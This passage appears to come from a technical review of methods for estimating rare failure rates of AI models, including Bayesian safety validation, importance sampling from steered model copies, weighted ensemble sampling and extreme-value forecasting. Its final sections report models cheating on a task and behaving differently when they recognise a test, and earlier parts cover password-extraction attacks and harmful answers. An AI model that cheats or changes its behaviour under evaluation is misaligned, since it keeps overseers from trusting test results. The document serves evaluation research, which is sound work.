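The published 15-fold improvement in variance over random testing is overstated, but the improvement over plain random draws is still large, at about fivefold. For 2,250 plain random draws at a failure rate of 1%, the relative variance should be about 0.044. The published baseline's variance is three times that, apparently because it gave segments random scores and sampled in proportion to them, which adds noise.

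### Three selection rules in rotation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, divide the budget among three rules. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process adapted to pass-or-fail results. In each round they make one run by each rule:

1. **Exploration:** run the input where the surrogate is most uncertain.
2. **Boundary refinement:** run an input whose predicted failure probability is near 50%, with a small bonus for uncertainty.
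3. **Failure sampling:** draw an input from the region where the surrogate predicts failures, in proportion to how common each input is in use.

The first two rules also favour common inputs at the start, but this preference fades as the test goes on.

Moss and colleagues tested what each rule contributes on an artificial problem with two separate square regions of failure, using a budget of 90 runs and five repetitions.

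| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Relative error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling | **70.7%** | 21.7% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 31.8% | 10.1% |
| All three | 29.8% | **3.6%** |

Exploration alone estimated the failure rate nearly as well as all three rules together, but found only about a seventh as many failures. Failure sampling alone found the most failures but estimated the rate poorly. Boundary refinement alone tended to follow the edge of one region and miss the other. All three rules together found less than half as many failures as failure sampling alone, but their estimate was six times as accurate.

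Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that detects runways for a landing aircraft. They varied two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 failed, but the estimated failure rate in operation was 0.58%. Reporting the raw share of 57% as the failure rate would have overstated it about a hundredfold. The same number of random tests would have found about six failures.

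The correction here relies on the surrogate. Moss and colleagues use it to classify 250,000 points on a grid, then add up the frequencies of the points where it predicts failure. If the surrogate misses a failing region, this sum will not show it. They could check the estimate against the true rate on the artificial problems, but the true rate for the runway detector is unknown.

For systems where the same input sometimes fails and sometimes passes, as with language models, the method instead weights the observed results by selection probability. It was tested on a simulated problem with one input variable, in which an agent has to find its position from noisy readings and fails on about 0.04% of runs. About 9% of the method's runs failed, roughly 220 times the share under random testing.

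### Weighting by how unusual the output is

Sapsis criticised the usual error criterion for sampling input directions that have no effect on the output. Blanchard and Sapsis (2021), in *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification*, offer a remedy for Gaussian processes. They multiply the surrogate's variance at each input by a weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p_\mu(\mu(x))}.$$

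The numerator is how common the input is, and the denominator is how common its predicted output is. We find the denominator by computing the surrogate's predictions for many inputs and measuring how densely the predictions cluster around each value.

Suppose a surrogate predicts severities spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 for 99% of requests, and between 0.1 and 1 for the rest. The density of predictions is 9.9 in the low range and 0.011 in the high range. Uncertainty about a prompt in the high range then counts about 890 times as much as uncertainty about an equally common prompt in the low range.

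One test problem was a simulated oscillator pushed by a random force, with two input variables. Its largest outputs came from rare inputs. A rule that minimised average error under expected use chose inputs from the centre, where they are common. After 60 runs it had chosen none from the extreme regions, so its surrogate could not reproduce the rare large outputs. The output-weighted rules chose inputs along a band that included those regions, and over 100 repetitions their estimates of the output distribution improved faster.

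The advantage of output weighting varied between tests. The simpler output-weighted rule did no better than its unweighted version on an eight-input model of water flow through a borehole. Tests with up to 30 inputs went well, but 27 of the 30 had no effect on the output, which Blanchard and Sapsis acknowledge favours their method.

They measured the error in the logarithm of the output's distribution, which gives rare outputs extra weight. This utility still minimises error, and it directs tests towards extremes because the quantity to be estimated includes them. However, the weight depends on the surrogate's prediction, so if the surrogate predicts 0.05 for a prompt that would score 0.9, the prompt gets the same low weight as a harmless one.

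### What prompts may lack

These methods work best when the score changes gradually with the input. Blanchard and Sapsis require the score to be Lipschitz continuous, which means there is a limit to how fast it can change as the input changes. For example, a car that brakes slightly later comes slightly closer to a collision, so runs with inputs close to a failure show that one is nearby.

A language model's failures may come without such a warning. On one of Kim and colleagues' problems, most of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A surrogate that treats 2/7 and 3/7 as similar would learn little from a pass on 3/7.

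Prompts have some structure that a surrogate can use, but the useful information can differ between models. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, simple text features ranked hidden failures about as well as embeddings did for Qwen. For Gemma, the top tenth of the ranking contained 1.73 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth with embeddings, but only 1.12 times as many with text features. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a similarity measure that worked for one model will work for another.

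Sinha and colleagues say that their method needs a real-valued score and is of limited use with pass-or-fail labels. For a language model, grading severity on a scale may provide such a score, as long as intermediate scores occur near severe failures. They do not occur when the model refuses a prompt but fully complies with a slightly reworded version.

Correcting the estimate by selection probabilities doesn't require smoothness. Waymo's pool was a finite list of recorded segments, and an evaluator can draw from a list of logged prompts in the same way, with known probabilities. A poor surrogate then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

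### Ways to combine the two aims

An evaluator can split the budget between the two goals, add their utilities, multiply them, or set a minimum for one and optimise the other. The table applies each approach to groups A, B and C with 1,000 runs and known failure probabilities. The value of the estimate is the lowest achievable variance divided by the plan's variance. The value of discovery is the plan's expected number of failures divided by 50, the highest expected number under any plan. Both values lie between 0 and 1.

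| Plan | Runs on A, B and C | Standard error of the failure rate, in percentage points | Expected failures | Chance of seeing C fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation alone | 475, 524, 1 | 0.060 | 5.3 | 5% |
| Half the budget for each aim | 238, 262, 500 | 0.085 | 28 | almost 100% |
| Sum, with 50% of the weight on discovery | 450, 549, 1 | 0.060 | 5.6 | 5% |
| Sum, with 55% of the weight on discovery | 0, 0, 1,000 | no estimate | 50 | almost 100% |
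| Product | 252, 311, 437 | 0.080 | 25 | almost 100% |
| Smallest error with at least a 95% chance of seeing C fail | 447, 494, 59 | **0.062** | 7.9 | 95% |

**Splitting the budget** guarantees runs for each aim. *Bayesian Sequential Design Based on Dual Objectives for Accelerated Life Tests* (2018) chooses the first runs by one criterion and the rest by another. An evaluator could explore first, then look for failures once the surrogate has data to guide the search. However, the runs set aside for the search are used even if it has almost no chance of finding a failure.

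**Adding the utilities** lets a high value on one aim make up for a value near zero on the other. In the example, the best plan jumps from almost pure estimation to pure search when the weight on discovery passes about 53%. The value of each aim rises roughly in proportion to the runs given to it, so a compromise has no advantage. If the value of discovery is instead the probability of seeing C fail, each further run on C adds less, and equal weights give C a sensible 77 runs.

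Combining two goals in a weighted sum can work well in practice. *Optimal designs for multi-response generalized linear models with applications in thermal spraying* (2013) plans four extra experiments on an industrial coating process, both to estimate a model's parameters and to test whether results differ from day to day. The best plan for either purpose was usually inefficient for the other. A plan that weighted the two purposes equally was efficient for the test and between 76% and 99% efficient for estimation, depending on the model.

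**Multiplying** the scores for the two aims rules out any plan that is worthless for one of them. Buchhorn and colleagues do this with accuracy and specificity. In *AAA* (2017), a method for choosing combinations of two drugs, the effect is deliberate. The safety utility drops to zero once the probability of toxicity passes a limit, so the product is zero however effective the dose is.

A utility that multiplies the precision of the estimate by the chance of a discovery can give strange results when failures are rare. Only ratios matter, so raising that chance from one in a million to two in a million makes up for halving the precision. If the evaluator puts the chance at exactly zero under every plan, every product is zero and the utility can't be used to rank the plans.

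**Setting a minimum** works best in this example. It raises the chance of seeing C fail from 5% to 95% and increases the standard error by only about 3%. Such a plan can be harder to compute in larger problems. Cheng and Yang (2019) explain that nearly all numerical methods convert the minimum into a weighted sum, and the main difficulty is finding the right weights.

The evaluator can tell before the test starts if a minimum requires too many runs. A 95% chance of seeing A fail would take nearly 30,000 runs, so no plan with 1,000 runs qualifies. A minimum based on a wrong guess of the failure rate is harder to notice. If C fails on 0.5% of runs instead of the guessed 5%, the 59 runs have only a 26% chance of showing a failure.

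## What if the failure is too rare to sample or absent from the pool?

A design can only divide runs among the inputs in the pool. That is little help if an input fails once in a million runs, if the failing input isn't in the pool, or if the model behaves differently when tested. Changing the utility function solves none of these problems.

### Inputs that almost never fail

By the zero-failure bound, an evaluator needs about three million runs without a failure to show that one input fails less than once in a million. People send language models billions of queries a day, so even that failure rate would mean thousands of failures daily.

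Many inputs that look safe fail occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five open models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. For each question, they graded one answer generated with randomness turned off, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
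|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model graded the answers, so some of these failures may be rare false alarms, as in Broadwater and Broadwater's test with 150 runs per prompt.

#### Sampling from a less safe copy

The earlier examples of importance sampling drew test inputs from a different distribution. Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and draw the answers from a different model, a less safe copy of the one under evaluation:

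1. Record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. The difference between the two averages is called a steering vector.
2. Add a multiple of this vector to the internal activity while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely.
3. Draw k answers from this steered copy and grade them.
4. Weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the steered copy, then add up the weights and divide by k.

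Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million runs and the steered copy does so in 10% of runs. In the ideal case, every harmful answer is exactly 100,000 times as likely from the copy. Then 500 runs of the copy produce about 50 harmful answers, each weighted by 1/100,000, and the standard error is about 13% of the true probability. Sampling the original model directly would take about 56 million runs to reach the same precision.

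Real weights vary much more. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words or parts of words the model writes one at a time), so small differences compound. If the two models differ by 2% on each token in the same direction, their probabilities for a 300-token answer differ by a factor of about 380.

Angell and colleagues limit this variation in two ways. The steered copy writes only the opening of the answer, and the original model writes the rest, so the remaining tokens don't affect the weight. They can also mix the two models' token probabilities, which limits how much any single token can raise the weight. They use the cross-entropy method on 10% of the questions to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point, then apply those settings to every question.

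With 1,000 answers per question, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or make things up when asked harmless but leading questions. In those tests, the reduction in answers needed was largest for the rarer behaviour.

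These checks don't cover failure rates as low as one in a million. At that rate, 10,000 direct answers have a 99% chance of containing no failure, and Angell and colleagues left out the questions for which the direct estimate was zero. Even at one in 10,000, the direct estimate is based on about one failure. Some of their published estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion for one question to Phi-4, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling.

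The steered copy also has to fail in the same ways as the original. In theory the copy only needs to give every answer some probability, however small, but in practice a reliable estimate can then take far too many runs. Suppose half of the original model's failures are of a kind that the copy produces once in 10,000 runs. A sample of 500 then has a 95% chance of missing that kind, in which case the estimate will be about half the true value. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, note that covering every kind of failure generally requires the information that the sampling is meant to provide.

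An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the failure rate of another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each question, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B gives a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in eight million runs, but 28% of the time for the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. This is another reason to spread runs over different prompts instead of repeating one.

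#### Copying promising answers halfway

A steered copy isn't the only way to reach rare answers. Weighted ensemble sampling, a method from molecular simulation, writes every token with the original model but spends more of the budget on answers that are starting to go wrong. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt it as follows:

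1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every answer by a few tokens.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups that seem about equally likely to end in failure.
4. Copy or drop answers at random so that each group has about the same number, and share the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

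Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and two look risky. After step 4 there are 50 of each. The harmless ones have a total weight of 0.98 and the risky ones 0.02, so each risky answer has a weight of 0.0004. If ten of the risky answers end in failure and none of the harmless ones do, the estimated failure probability is 0.4%. Finishing the original 100 answers would have produced 0.4 failures on average, so most such tests would have had no failures.

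The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise than direct sampling. The first few words of an answer may give no sign of harm, so Liu and colleagues first group answers by the model's internal activity and switch to a harm score once there is enough text to judge.

They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, estimating how often one opening leads to a toxic story. With the best grouping, weighted ensemble sampling needed about 45% as many runs as direct sampling. With grouping by the harm score throughout, it needed 2.6 times as many runs as direct sampling, and with random grouping, more than five times as many.

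A single estimate was still very rough. The true probability was about 1.2 in 100,000, and with 14,336 runs the best version's estimates had a standard deviation 1.6 times that probability. Liu and colleagues report that the average of its estimates over 40 repetitions was within 4.2% of the reference value. However, the reference value came from about 1.05 million direct runs, which works out at only 13 toxic stories, so it is uncertain by about 28%.

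The steered-copy method also did poorly on this task, where the spread of its estimates implies that it needed about 1.6 times as many runs as direct sampling. The 10- to 20-fold savings that Angell and colleagues found therefore don't carry over to every model and behaviour. On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, weighted ensemble sampling came closer to the reference than the steered copy in three highlighted categories, with errors of 14% to 26% compared with 31% to 129%. However, these failures weren't very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, and each result is an average of only five repetitions.

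Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage if the evaluator later widens the definition of failure. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the test, which raised the true failure probability from 0.004% to 0.029%. With the better groupings, the same weighted stories gave an estimate of 0.029%. The steered copy's stories gave an estimate of 0.012%, because the copy had learned to write the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted as failures.

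Weighted ensemble sampling cannot help much when a failure gives no warning. If a harmless answer turns harmful only in its last few words, the evaluator has no earlier sign by which to group the unfinished answers. Both methods also need more access than an ordinary user has. The steered copy requires the model's weights. Weighted ensemble sampling works best with access to the model's internal activity, although the version that uses only the harm score just needs a way to continue unfinished answers.

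Neither method chooses the prompts. Collecting 500 answers to each prompt in a pool of 1,000 still takes 500,000 runs, so the evaluator needs a design to choose which prompts to study this closely.

### Failing inputs outside the pool

A pool of 1,000 prompts may contain none of the dangerous prompts that a model will receive among its first million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst prompts in the test to try to predict how dangerous those unseen prompts will be.

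They measure the failure probability of every test prompt, even when it is far too small to produce a visible failure. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their forecast assumes that, for large n,

$$\ln\frac{1}{Q(n)}=C\,n^{-c}.$$

They estimate C and c from the ten highest failure probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

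Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, one prompt in 10,000 will have a failure probability above 1%, and one in 100,000 above 10%. The evaluator can then predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail about one time in ten, even though they may never have seen a failure.

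Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from up to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst of up to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the test scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

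Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes very little computation. In a smaller trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a relevant keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. The methods of Angell and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues could estimate failure probabilities for whole answers with less computation.

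Extrapolating from the ten highest values to future prompts also requires the test prompts to be a random sample of the prompts expected in use. If an evaluator chose the test prompts using a discovery utility, the highest values would come from a deliberate search, and the forecast would be too high. Neyman allocation would also distort the forecast by giving some groups too many runs. An evaluator could correct for this with weights if the selection probabilities are known, or keep a separate random sample for the forecast.

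The evaluator can still decide how many times to run each prompt in a random sample. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts unlikely to be among the ten highest, since only those ten affect the forecast.

#### When a kind of failure is missing from the test

The forecast covers prompts that the evaluator hasn't seen, but it assumes that they follow the same pattern as the tested ones. Schwarzer and Niekum show what happens when this is false. They divide the error in the forecast into parts:

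$$\text{forecast}-\text{true worst score}=T+C_{\text{shape}}-G+\text{remainder}.$$

T comes from fitting a line to a few of the highest values. On average it makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. C_shape can have either sign, depending on how quickly high scores become rare. G is positive, and makes the forecast too low, when a rare, dangerous kind of input is missing from the test but present in use. The test results don't show how large G is.

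In the earlier examples with groups A, B and C, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none from C. If it contains none, the highest failure probabilities in the sample are all 1%, from group B, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts is also about 1%. Those 100,000 prompts would include about ten from C, each with a failure probability of 5%.

Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in a test where a language model has to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, and 0.32% were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast tended to be too low.

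They also took prompts from real conversations that had been marked as toxic, and measured the probability that the model's reply to each would begin with a word from a blocklist. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only a third of their tests, but a single model wrote their prompts for each substance from one instruction. Real prompts are more varied, so the result from Jones and colleagues is probably the better guide only when future inputs are as uniform as the test inputs.

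A change in the mix of inputs can cause the same problem. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two input distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough, so an evaluator can't rule out the problem by checking that the test prompts resemble typical use.

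The proposed remedy changes the model by training it on many sets of prompts, each split into a small test set and a large deployment set, until the scores in the small set predict the worst scores in the large one. In the password test, this training cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and greatly reduced the chance of a leak.

Without safeguards, the training can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one version, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore ignores training signals that would raise a risk score. They tested the training only on models with up to 8 billion parameters and on kinds of prompts that also appeared in the training sets. The method doesn't protect against kinds of failure that nobody has thought to include.

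#### Writing new inputs

ProEval and similar methods generate new test inputs, so they can find failures that are absent from the original pool. A failure on a generated prompt does not show how often the model will fail in use, because nobody knows what share of real prompts will resemble that one. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may also miss common ones by searching the wrong kinds of input.

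If test prompts are generated, the existing pool no longer has to contain one that triggers the failure, but the generator has to be able to write one. If a generator writes the dangerous kind of prompt once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 generated prompts have about a 10% chance of including one. A better selection rule doesn't help until such a prompt exists. Different generators, human testers and samples of real conversations may all miss some failures, but they are less likely to miss the same ones.

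An evaluator can use extrapolation to choose between prompt generators. To find the most dangerous prompt on a fixed budget, Jones and colleagues compared generating prompts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generating 10 to 100 times as many with the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. Choosing by forecasts from a small sample of each was right in 63% of cases, while always choosing the generator that was more often better was right in 54%. When the two generators' worst prompts differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

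### Models that behave differently under test

Every method so far assumes that a prompt has the same failure probability in a test as in use. The expected-utility rule uses a single θ for both. A model that behaves differently when there are signs of a test breaks this assumption, even if the pool contains the requests that cause failures in use.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares safety tests with real use at OpenAI. It covers long tasks in which an AI agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models handled these decisions less well in the tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made the models look worse than they were.

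Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose, which suggests that some models failed because they misunderstood what they were meant to do.

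The gap can go the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used only one task, and its author calls the work very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding about merely announcing a test.

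For an evaluator who wants the failure probability in use, the expected squared error of an unbiased test estimate is

$$\text{variance}+(\theta_{\text{test}}-\theta_{\text{use}})^2.$$

An error-minimising design reduces only the variance of the estimate. Suppose a model fails on 3% of runs in the test and 1% in use. After 10,000 test runs, the standard error is 0.17 percentage points, but the estimate is still about two percentage points too high. Importance-sampling weights don't correct this, because they adjust for how often each input occurs, not for changes in how the model responds to it.

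Searching for failures may make the problem worse, because prompts selected or written to provoke them may look less like ordinary requests and be easier for a model to recognise as tests. Some of the failures found may occur only in tests, and the search may miss others if the model behaves better when tested.

Evaluators can narrow the gap with more realistic prompts, and they can also measure it. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track it directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It treats each method as incomplete.

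Measuring the gap for rare failures still takes a large sample of real use. If a model fails on 0.1% of real requests, a sample of 10,000 correctly graded outputs would contain about ten failures, leaving the failure rate in use uncertain by about a third. The evaluator can't reduce this uncertainty by adding test runs, because the missing information is about real use.
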